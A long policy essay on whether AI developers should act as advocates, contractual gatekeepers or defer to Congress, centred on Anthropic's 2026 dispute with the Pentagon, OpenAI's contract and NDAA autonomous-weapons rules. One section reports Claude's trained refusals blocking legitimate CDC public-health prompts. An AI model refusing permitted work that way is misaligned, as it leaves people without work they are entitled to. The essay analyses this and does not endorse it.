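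Open advocacy also lets people see what the advocate wants and allow for it. A company that writes an essay or registers its lobbyists has declared an interest. That interest is harder to see when a company disguises its preferences as technical findings, which Pielke calls stealth advocacy, or negotiates the terms in a contract that the government later redacts.

Most importantly, open advocacy leaves the decision with public authorities. If Congress rejects a ban on buying personal data, voters know whom to blame, and a later Congress can pass one. Neuberger argues for leaving the decision to government, but she writes that it is never enough for an agency to ask whether something is lawful, because the law always trails technology. She adds that agencies must reveal enough for an informed citizen to judge whether their conduct is consistent with constitutional protections. Her case is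 weaker when agencies don't meet that standard.

### Money, self-interest and secrecy

The most obvious objection is that money decides who gets heard. A professor who thinks Anthropic is wrong about autonomous weapons cannot hire a team of lobbyists. Defenders can reply that Meta and Amazon will lobby whatever Anthropic does, so if it stopped, lawmakers would hear less from a company that wants limits. That justifies Anthropic's lobbying, but it does not help the professor. Publishing the evidence behind Anthropic's claims would help more, because critics without lobbyists could check it. Election spending is harder to defend than lobbying because it helps choose the people who will make a decision instead of trying to persuade them, and a company's promise to respect their decision is worth less if it paid to put them in office.

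Safety warnings may also protect a company's market position. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that Amodei portrays his company as an "honest broker" and treats the commercial race as inevitable, although leaders like him choose to compete. Amodei's company doesn't fit Pielke's definition of an honest broker, since Amodei recommends particular policies.

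Readers can test this suspicion by asking who would gain from each proposal. Export controls on chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so they deserve a skeptical look. The testing proposal would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which spares small companies but could slow one that is trying to catch up. A ban on buying Americans' data would help Anthropic in a less obvious way, because it would also bind OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic would no longer lose business by refusing the work alone, as it does now. A proposal can serve its author and still be right, so it should be judged on whether the evidence for it holds up when someone else examines it. Amodei accepts part of the criticism. He counts AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power and asks for close scrutiny of them.

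The third objection is that secrecy keeps a developer from saying what it knows. How much this limits the developer depends on the subject. Amodei could make his whole argument about purchased data from two public facts: the law permits the purchases, and models can analyze text in bulk. An argument about autonomous weapons depends much more on test results that the military may classify. A company could still brief members of Congress who are cleared to see the results, but the public would lose most of the benefit of open argument.

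### Arguing and refusing at the same time

Advocates are harder to tell from gatekeepers in real negotiations than in theory, where the advocate is the one who signs the contract. In his statement of February 26, Amodei told the public why some uses of AI are dangerous and told the Pentagon that he would not accept its clause. The two courts that later ruled on the case disagreed about whether the government had punished the public warning or the refusal.

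Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit treated the statement as a refusal. His reasoning, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for safety restrictions since its founding, yet throughout 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon did nothing against it and awarded it a contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only once the talks had failed. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy, but saw no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion.

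Judge Lin in California treated the same statement as criticism. She noted that the punishment came the day after Amodei spoke publicly. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and she took this to mean public pressure, since the private talks had stayed polite. Government lawyers argued that speech connected with contract negotiations has no protection. She rejected that argument and held that Anthropic was engaging in protected speech when it explained its red lines and the reasons for them, in private as well as in public.

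To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a company that refused the clause quietly, or one that criticized it publicly but signed. The government told Lin that it would have seen the same risk in a silent refusal, but nobody can check that. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) describes Anthropic's claim as one of punishment for publicly expressing its positions "and sticking to" them. Anthropic did both, which makes it hard to tell which one the government was reacting to.

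The uncertainty may discourage advocates who don't want to refuse anything. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. Katsas's timeline offers them some reassurance, because Anthropic's general campaigning had gone on for two years without harming it. A developer would probably run less risk if it published its views before negotiations began and argued for a law covering every supplier rather than for terms in its own contract.

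Even so, signing could require developers to help with uses they sincerely oppose. A company that wants more testing of a weapon can lose the argument and keep supplying the model without much embarrassment. But Amodei has called domestic mass surveillance "entirely illegitimate". If the law permitted it and the Pentagon asked for it, the advocate role would require him to provide Claude for it while he urged Congress to forbid it.

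## The case for developers as gatekeepers

A developer can also refuse to take part in a use it considers illegitimate, accepting that the customer may buy from someone else. Supporters of this role believe that a company bears some responsibility for what people do with its product, even when the use is legal. They can believe this without thinking that companies are wiser than governments.

### Responsibility for foreseeable harm

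Developers that sell a government a model they know will fail at a task share the blame for the resulting harm, even though the government chose to use it. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), Amodei said in a statement on February 26, 2026 that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". If Anthropic expects Claude to choose some targets wrongly in such weapons, it can foresee that those errors will kill people nobody meant to kill.

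A warning shifts responsibility most convincingly when the person warned is also the one at risk. Anthropic can warn the Pentagon, but the people in danger are civilians near the target, who never get to weigh the risk. This weakens the answer defenders of the informant role would give, that a developer has done its duty once it warns the buyer.

Surveillance is a different problem because it can cause harm even when the model works correctly. A more accurate model would profile Americans more effectively, so the developer would still be responsible even if it reported the error rate.

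The harm also has to be reasonably likely. OpenAI says the Pentagon made clear in their talks that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But the blogger thezvi reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), partly from private sources, that in the final days of talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon offered compromises on other wording but insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Both accounts could be true if officials considered such analysis lawful and did not call it surveillance. Anthropic would then have had a specific use to worry about.

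### Human rights duties

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, make this kind of responsibility a general standard for companies. Under the principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, and should try to prevent abuses directly linked to its products through its business relationships, including those with governments. This responsibility goes beyond obeying national law, and it applies whether or not the state meets its own obligations. A company that follows the principles therefore cannot agree to "any lawful use" without also considering whether that use could contribute to human rights abuses.

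A developer should investigate how its customers might harm people, use its influence to prevent that, and consider ending the relationship if its influence fails. Setting a red line is one way to use that influence, which is usually greatest before the developer signs a contract. After signing, the developer cannot investigate much if its model runs on a classified network.

The principles are not legally binding, though, and they don't require a company to write prohibitions. A developer whose warnings persuaded officials to drop a dangerous project would have met the standard without forbidding anything. The principles also cover everyone's rights, so they don't justify Anthropic adopting a ban on mass surveillance that protects only Americans.

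### Freedom to decline, and a check on officials

Wiblin argues that a democracy must let people refuse work they oppose without crushing government retaliation, and that states such as China and North Korea claim the right to make offers nobody can refuse. Thayer, who sides with the Pentagon, accepts that a company may decline government business. But being free to refuse doesn't make a refusal right, since a developer could also refuse to help the government with a vaccine.

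A stronger reason for refusing is that officials may interpret the law to suit themselves. Shoker, who is critical of the companies' policies, finds it understandable that Anthropic balked at "all lawful purposes". She cites the Bush administration's torture memos and the Obama administration's decision to exclude certain civilians from its count of drone strike deaths. Government lawyers found ways to permit such conduct, though independent lawyers have called it plainly illegal.

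Under an "any lawful use" clause, those same lawyers would decide what the clause permits. A specific ban makes it easier for an uneasy officer to object, because the officer can say that the contract forbids a project without having to win an argument about the Constitution. Officials can still ignore the contract in secret, so the ban is only a modest check. It is most valuable for a few grave uses that the other branches of government might discover too late.

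### Fixed limits and case-by-case approval

These arguments support narrow gatekeeping, in which a developer rules out a few uses before the sale, much more than broad gatekeeping, in which it approves or rejects uses one at a time. An official can read a fixed limit, decide whether to accept it, and plan around it. If the developer has to approve each case, the official doesn't know the answer until an operation is under way, and the developer has to judge events it knows little about.

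Anthropic says it wanted only the narrow kind of gatekeeping. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that the company had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Sarah Heck, its head of policy, gave a sworn account of the negotiations that *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reproduces in part. She said Anthropic had offered a clause stating that its license did not confer "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". The offer suggests that Anthropic did not want to approve missions.

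Michael's claim that the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic for exceptions shows how a narrow limit can turn into a broad one. Any fixed rule will sometimes forbid something sensible, such as shooting down a missile when there is no time for a human decision. If the company grants exceptions by phone, it becomes a participant in the operation. It could avoid this by writing exceptions into the contract, such as one for automatic missile defense, and accepting that the remaining ban will sometimes be wrong. The military would have to accept that too, or buy another model for those cases.

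### Three ways to enforce a limit

Anthropic relied mainly on a written ban. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's clause and tried to keep control through its software and how it deployed its models. A developer can also train the model to refuse, and both companies do this to some extent.

| | Contractual ban (Anthropic) | "All lawful purposes" with safeguards (OpenAI) | Trained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
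| Who applies the limit during an operation | officials and contractors | OpenAI's software and staff, by its own account | the model |
| Whether the developer can see the use | no | to some degree, by its own account | not on a classified network |
| How it can fail | someone ignores or misreads the ban | lawyers read the terms narrowly, or the Pentagon objects when the software blocks lawful work | the model refuses legitimate work or doesn't recognize a forbidden use |

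### Anthropic's contractual ban

The Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither enforce its limits nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. Much therefore depended on how those limits were worded. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports the company's complaint that the Pentagon's last offer was presented as a compromise but contained "legalese" that would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will".

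By thezvi's account, Michael proposed that the Pentagon would ensure human oversight of the AI system and keep the ability to override or disable it "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought the phrase would let the Pentagon decide no override was appropriate. The Pentagon may have had a good reason to want that freedom, since an enemy might seize control of an off switch. But a promise the Pentagon could suspend whenever it thought best would not limit it much, and Anthropic had no way to monitor how officials would use the discretion.

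Even with a perfectly worded ban, Anthropic could only have complained, sued or stopped supplying the model if it learned of a breach. It had also promised that if the Pentagon replaced Claude, it would keep its models available for as long as the transition required, to avoid disrupting military operations. That promise makes the company a safer supplier but would slow any withdrawal. The chief advantage of Anthropic's method is that everyone can see the limit in advance. In her dissent at the D.C. Circuit, quoted by Bot Mutiny, Judge Henderson called it "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

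### OpenAI's contract and safeguards

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. thezvi writes that the company had begun negotiating only two days earlier, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted this was not enough time. OpenAI announced three red lines. It would not allow its technology to be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

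The contract language that OpenAI published is looser than these red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where legal rules or Pentagon policy require human control. Shoker doubts that even the public red line is clear, because a model might be part of an autonomous weapon without "directing" it.

OpenAI also relies on limits on where its models run for protection beyond this wording. It will not put them on "edge devices", computers in the field such as one aboard a drone, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need one. According to thezvi, Anthropic considers this restriction unimportant because the military would run the model in the cloud anyway. The companies may be thinking of different weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link needs a model on board, but a system that chooses targets for many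 connected drones could run in a distant data center.

OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later government could not loosen the contract by loosening the rules. The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, which gives some support to this reading. But it cites the surveillance laws without excluding later amendments, and thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's reading.

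On March 2, after a weekend of criticism, OpenAI added a ban on the deliberate surveillance, tracking or monitoring of "U.S. persons". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called the new contract language an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, because current law lets intelligence agencies analyze purchased data about Americans. In comments reproduced by thezvi, he then imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around it. The contract mentions the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which defines surveillance as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that analyzing purchased location records isn't surveillance. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply watching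 someone over time, so a single question about who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York might count as neither. Carson said only that officials might interpret the contract this way.

OpenAI's answer to such lawyers is its "safety stack", the classifiers and other software around the model, which it says it fully controls. If so, OpenAI can block Carson's mosque query whatever the Pentagon's lawyers think. But thezvi reports that both sides in Anthropic's talks believed an "all lawful use" clause would make it a breach of contract to build software that deliberately refuses lawful requests. The published language doesn't establish whether the Pentagon must let OpenAI's software block lawful uses.

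In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called the OpenAI arrangement "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence because OpenAI had just replaced his company. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. If its safety stack works as described, OpenAI has the better claim to practical control, though Anthropic's ban was clearer about what officials could not do. An agreement with both protections would have been stronger, because a company has to see a breach to act on it and needs a clear term to prove that it was a breach.

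### Trained refusals

Training a model to refuse is the method that most resembles broad gatekeeping, although no employee of the developer takes part in the individual decisions. When Claude applies general principles to new requests, it in effect decides each one separately.

A developer's safeguards can block legitimate government work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Public health agencies ask about dangerous germs, and a model trained not to help anyone make biological weapons may have trouble telling their questions from a terrorist's. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model, and described the issue as "almost resolved" in one of the emails between Amodei and Michael. The federal court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the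 CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

The CDC case shows that refusals can stop legitimate work and that a cooperative developer can fix them. The case is less reassuring for a commander who cannot wait for a fix, and the D.C. Circuit counted such refusals against Anthropic.

Buyers respond by asking for models that refuse less. The disputed OpenAI document that The Intercept obtained defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that they agreed that day to a contract with the same version number as the disputed document. But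 the government's lawyer eventually said that the disputed document was not the final version.

Even if the wording had survived, it might not have meant a model without limits. The Intercept found that consumer ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes, and a military that may lawfully conduct such strikes has an obvious reason to want a model that will help. Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, thinks the phrase probably refers to a model with few safeguards or none. OpenAI says it does not provide the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models. A refusal rate cannot settle this, because a model that refuses one request in ten thousand might still refuse the most important one. A useful contract would state which refusals remain and let the Pentagon test them before deployment.

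### Vague and changeable policies

Shoker's main objection is that the companies' promises are too vague to rely on. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's open-source models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the work would have to comply with the company's usage policy. Shoker, who gave feedback on such policies when she worked at OpenAI, finds this one ambiguous. A model that turns a commander's spoken order into digital instructions for a swarm might count as part of a weapon or as a harmless transcription tool. She recalls that Google defended its part in Project Maven in 2018 by calling its object detection software "non-offensive", although the software helped choose targets.

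She also worries that Amodei might support fully autonomous weapons once they become reliable. In her view, democracy cannot survive on the goodwill of rich chief executives, and the public doesn't have to accept ethical standards that private companies set.

Gatekeepers can meet part of this objection by being more specific. A company can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes, but it needs the other party's agreement to change a signed contract. It could publish its red lines with definitions and worked examples, such as whether speech software for a drone swarm is allowed, and announce any change before it takes effect. A limit based on reliability ought to change when the evidence does, provided the company says beforehand what evidence would be enough. These steps would make a company's promises easier to check, but the company would still decide what to promise.

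### Uses that the two red lines leave out

In a brief supporting neither side in the California case, four human rights groups criticized Anthropic for forbidding too little (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account*, 2026). They argue that the ban on fully autonomous weapons does not address the danger of AI that recommends targets for people to approve. Such systems can shorten the process of finding, tracking and killing someone from days or weeks to seconds, and the groups say that human approval at that speed is little more than a rubber stamp.

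They give Claude's role in the bombing of Iran as an example and cite an estimate of more than 1,200 civilians killed by mid-March 2026. That figure covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how many people died because of AI recommendations or would have lived if analysts had chosen the targets without them. The objection to hasty approval doesn't depend on the number, because an officer who has four seconds to review a target may be no more in control than one who has none. Anthropic's ban nevertheless treats the two cases as opposites.

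Anthropic could answer that it can't judge individual strikes, and that trying to would lead it into the case-by-case control the Pentagon feared. But a contract could address the problem with a narrow rule, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target, or a ban on using Claude to nominate targets until independent testers had measured how often reviewers catch its mistakes. The Pentagon would probably resist such terms more than the two red lines, because they would affect work it was already doing.

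The groups also object that Anthropic's limits permit the mass surveillance of non-citizens living in the United States. Amodei singles out domestic surveillance on the grounds that a government can use it to entrench itself against its own people. That may explain why he considers it especially dangerous, but the government also has power over a foreign student whom its police can arrest. OpenAI uses the term "U.S. persons," which in American surveillance law usually includes permanent residents but not people on temporary visas. The UN Guiding Principles make no exception for foreigners, which supports the groups' objection.

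The groups go further than Anthropic does on responsibility. They argue that international law binds both the company and the Pentagon, and that corporate officers could face prosecution if the military uses Claude to commit war crimes. If they are right, a developer that forbids such uses would be avoiding complicity in a crime as well as acting on its values.

### Private vetoes and democracy

Critics from opposite sides think companies should not have this power. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said before the February deadline that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Khlaaf, who wants stricter limits on military AI than the Pentagon does, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations".

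Wiblin replies that people may care about what a government decides as well as who decides it. Someone can believe that cities should control zoning and still oppose a mayor who blocks all new housing. But the mayor's critic can only vote and speak out, while Anthropic also has a product that the military was using on its classified networks. A better reply is that a developer who sets a narrow limit decides only what it will supply. The government keeps its own powers and can still buy another model, build one, or ask Congress to change the law.

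This reply to the democratic objection becomes less convincing as more developers adopt the same limit. If one of eight suppliers refuses to work on autonomous weapons, the government can still turn to the others, so the refusal may accomplish little. If all eight refuse, they may prevent the use, but a few executives will have made a rule for the whole country.

Developers could reduce the conflict by treating their limits as temporary where no law covers a use. They could promise to reconsider a ban once Congress had debated the use and set conditions for it. That would fit Amodei's complaint that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. A company that considers a use wrong in itself might still decline after Congress approved it, but it would then have to justify this by its freedom to refuse rather than by a gap in the law.

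## The case for leaving the limits to legislatures

A developer willing to lift a ban once Congress has debated the use already treats Congress as the better judge. Some lawyers and policy analysts go further and argue that neither a company nor a defense secretary should write these rules. They disagree about how much of a role that leaves the developer.

### A private negotiation over public rules

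A week before Hegseth announced the designation, Rozenshtein (2026) objected to the negotiations themselves in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*. He wrote that a cabinet secretary and a startup's chief executive were haggling over how the military would use AI, with "no democratic input and no durable constraints". Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who used to work on national security at the Justice Department.

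He thinks both had a point. Like Zegart, he would not want the F-35's manufacturer choosing its missions, but he would let Anthropic keep its red lines as long as the Pentagon could buy elsewhere.

Rozenshtein imagines a future administration, of either party, that takes office in 2029 and finds that xAI will not support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who cheered Anthropic because they distrust Hegseth would probably want that president to be free to drop xAI. Rozenshtein also finds Anthropic's two bans less obviously right without Trump in office. An intelligence agency might find a real threat by analyzing public information with AI, and some autonomous weapons might spare both soldiers and civilians. Reasonable people disagree about this, and he thinks settling such disagreements is Congress's job.

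Rozenshtein also argues that a developer's limit matters only while the government buys from that developer, whereas a statute binds every supplier and every president until Congress repeals it. Congress could tell the military which AI systems it may buy and on what conditions. It could also decide what companies must build into, or leave out of, the models they sell to the government. Congress could therefore require or forbid a model to refuse certain tasks, and a company that disagreed would have to give up its government sales. Rozenshtein's approach leaves the developer free to decline a sale but gives it little say over what happens afterward.

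Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, leaves developers a somewhat larger role. Castro is a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters. He wants Congress to set the legal boundaries, the Pentagon to publish detailed doctrine on human control and auditing, and companies to take part in regular consultations. The Pentagon would keep the final say over lawful uses, but developers could keep safeguards in their models, much as aerospace contractors set testing requirements and operating limits for their products. Castro argues that this second layer of protection can catch errors that the military's own checks miss.

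Castro's two wishes can conflict, because software that catches an officer's mistake may also block a deliberate, lawful order. If the Pentagon has the final say, it must be able to override that software. The safeguard would then protect against accidents but do little to prevent a bad decision that the law allows.

### Why a contract is a poor place for policy

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, explains why contracts cannot replace statutes. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, so OpenAI's limits do not bind Google or xAI. Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a process for disputes. "Other transaction" agreements, such as the four the Pentagon signed in July 2025, fall outside that regulation, so a developer has only the remedies it negotiated.

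If OpenAI discovered that an agency was using its model in a way it believed the contract prohibited, the government would interpret the disputed clause first and act on its interpretation. Under an ordinary contract, OpenAI would usually have to keep supplying the model while it pursued a claim, which might win it money months or years later. It could end the agreement if the terms allowed, but by then the agency would already have used the model. Even withdrawing the model may not be possible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

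She is equally critical of how the terms get written. OpenAI rewrote its surveillance clause within days of signing, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then announced the new wording on X. Public pressure improved the clause, but no legislator voted on it, and it did not bind any other supplier.

The same approach may spread to civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has drafted a clause that would forbid AI systems from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The federal government is also cutting back the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so more depends on what each company can negotiate.

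Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions and gives developers no lasting role. She concedes that OpenAI's safety software may be "the most meaningful protection available", at least on paper, because it could stop a forbidden use as it happens. But she reads Hegseth's January memorandum as aimed at both such software and contract terms. Altman told employees he hoped that good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests the software would last only as long as the government tolerated it.

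### Approving each system in advance

Even a willing Congress could not foresee every choice that goes into building a government AI system. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, takes this as a reason for Congress to judge particular systems as well as write general rules. O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes the following procedure:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the government functions most open to abuse. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
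2. A statute forbids the use of AI in those functions unless Congress has approved it.
3. Agencies build and test prototypes with generous funding, and brief the relevant committees as they go.
4. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal covering the system, its safeguards, who may use it and for what, and which later changes are allowed.
5. Congress negotiates amendments and passes an ordinary law permitting that one deployment.

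The default ban resembles the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the use of regular troops in domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it. O'Keefe would exempt testing, and would probably also exempt narrow AI systems, which are unlikely to replace civil servants on a large scale.

He illustrates the danger with a system that combines records the government already holds lawfully, such as purchased data, security camera footage and mortgage applications. The system looks for signs of crime, obtains warrants for more information, and decides whom to recommend for prosecution. It might expose thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could also use it to pursue opponents while ignoring its friends, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out.

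Today such a government would need many investigators and prosecutors, some of whom would object, leak or fear going to prison, while a model trained to obey would do none of these things. O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems come to do most of a department's work, Congress should examine them as closely as the Senate examines the department head's nomination.

Under this scheme a developer would build prototypes knowing that Congress might reject them. It would have a legal duty to refuse to help an agency deploy an unapproved system, with civil and criminal penalties for willful violations. It could then turn down a request because no statute authorized the system, without appealing to its own values. The scheme covers only part of the dispute with Anthropic, because O'Keefe's candidates are domestic. They would include mass surveillance of Americans but not an autonomous weapon in a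 foreign war.

### The Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons

Congress usually regulates the military through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defense policy bill that is one of the few bills it passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, 2026, by 18 votes to 9. The AI provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and include substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee's Republican majority accepted these provisions.

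The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It would also require the Pentagon to design and use its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". In practice:

- operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and shut it down
- fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control
- the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets
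- the Pentagon's testing office must check that it works as expected against realistic, adapting enemies
- the Pentagon must keep a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses

The bill also forbids using AI or autonomous systems to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These rules would not enact Anthropic's ban. The phrase about human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the directive does not require manual control. A person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Anthropic's contract excluded such weapons, while the committee encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If this bill became law, a developer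 that had promised to follow Congress on autonomous weapons would have to give up a blanket ban unless it could show that its model was too unreliable.

Putting the standard into law would still limit the executive, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. On June 5, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that Kelly's provision would effectively override that order. That may overstate its effect, because the bill would preserve the words "appropriate levels" but officials could change their minds about which levels are appropriate. The more specific requirements, such as the shutdown mechanism and the targeting records, would be harder to reinterpret.

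The House Armed Services Committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its policy, which must include procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force.

Several Democrats wanted stricter limits than the Senate committee adopted. Its text protects Americans from domestic surveillance less specifically than rival bills do, Liang writes, and it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *HALO Act of 2026*, short for Human Authority in Lethal Operations. Another Senate bill, S. 4697 (published on GovInfo), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. Read literally, the "or" means the definition would cover a system that only finds targets for people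 to attack, the kind of system human rights groups criticized Anthropic for allowing.

Critics outside Congress share some of these concerns. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in the protection of civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to add robust guardrails. The testing office may also be short of staff, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds just as the bill would give it more work.

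### Waivers

Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before deployment. At the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Any of the reviewers can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the process for an "urgent military need". As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael is one of the officials who must approve a weapon, and he can also ask for the review to be waived.

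Congress has responded by requiring more reporting. The 2024 law requires a briefing whenever the directive changes, the 2025 law requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 law requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must be unclassified and include the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it should last. However, the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than planned. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

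The Senate bill does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether they would still be allowed under it. One could argue that a statute overrides any exception it does not mention. But the bill would write the existing review process into law, and a Pentagon lawyer could reply that the waiver is part of that process.

Some waiver power is probably necessary, since the 90-second missile attack Michael describes could defeat any rule that legislators write in advance. Congress could control it better by stating what counts as urgent and making each waiver expire unless an official renews it and explains why.

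### A bill held up by other disputes

The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, after an earlier attempt to bring it to the floor failed (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026; Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). In the Senate, the bill needed 60 votes to reach the floor and got 50, with 46 against. Democrats were protesting the war in Iran and the growth of military spending, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran war budget topline* (2026). Even Kelly had voted against the bill in committee, citing its cost and the administration's decision to go to war in defiance of Congress. Senate leaders withdrew the motion to take it up on July 23.

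Negotiators evidently continued without a Senate vote. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the House had passed with the Senate committee's bill. The House Rules Committee's new text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8 and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Both chambers still had to pass that text, and the provisions in the committee versions described above are binding only if they are in the final law.

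Proposals on AI have their best chance of becoming law as part of an annual bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, but disputes unrelated to AI can then hold them up. The provision on human control of weapons stalled without any senator having to vote against it.

### Can Congress do the job?

The most obvious objection is that legislatures are slow. The fiscal 2026 NDAA required the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing its AI models, but gave it until June 2027 and did not require any assessments of major systems before January 2028. Developers release frontier models many times a year. Basumallik and colleagues suggest shorter deadlines, regular briefings, and a sunset clause that would make Congress revisit detailed weapons rules after one or two years. Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A test designed for today's language models may be useless in 2028,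 but a rule that an identified officer must answer for each use of force would still make sense.

Legislators also know much less about the technology than the companies do, and their definitions can leave out important systems. The 2026 law counts an AI system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a powerful targeting tool with 40 users would not count. O'Keefe wants Congress to have its own experts, as it did until it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. His version would have separate staffs for the majority and minority parties, plus staff with security clearances and secure computers for examining classified systems. These experts would still need test results from developers and the Pentagon, but they could question those results.

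The objection that Congress is gridlocked is harder to answer. O'Keefe replies that Congress has controlled military details before, since early Congresses set the number of troops and even their daily rations. Under his proposal, the executive would also have to wait for Congress before going ahead with a Protected Use Case, whereas now it can usually do anything that no law forbids. That would prevent some abuses but also delay some useful tools, so the case for it depends on keeping the list of Protected Use Cases short. But Congress would first have to enact the ban, which needs either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, and a president who wants AI models free of vendors' restrictions is unlikely to sign it.

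Public opinion might eventually push Congress to act, but the poll Wiblin reports compares companies only with the military, so it does not show whether Americans would prefer Congress to decide.

### What a developer should do before there is a law

People who agree that Congress should set the limits can still disagree about what a developer should do until it does. Neuberger thinks Anthropic should have accepted the existing legal limits and asked Congress for more. Rozenshtein would let Anthropic keep its red lines and lose the contract. Castro would allow safeguards in the model but give the Pentagon the final say.

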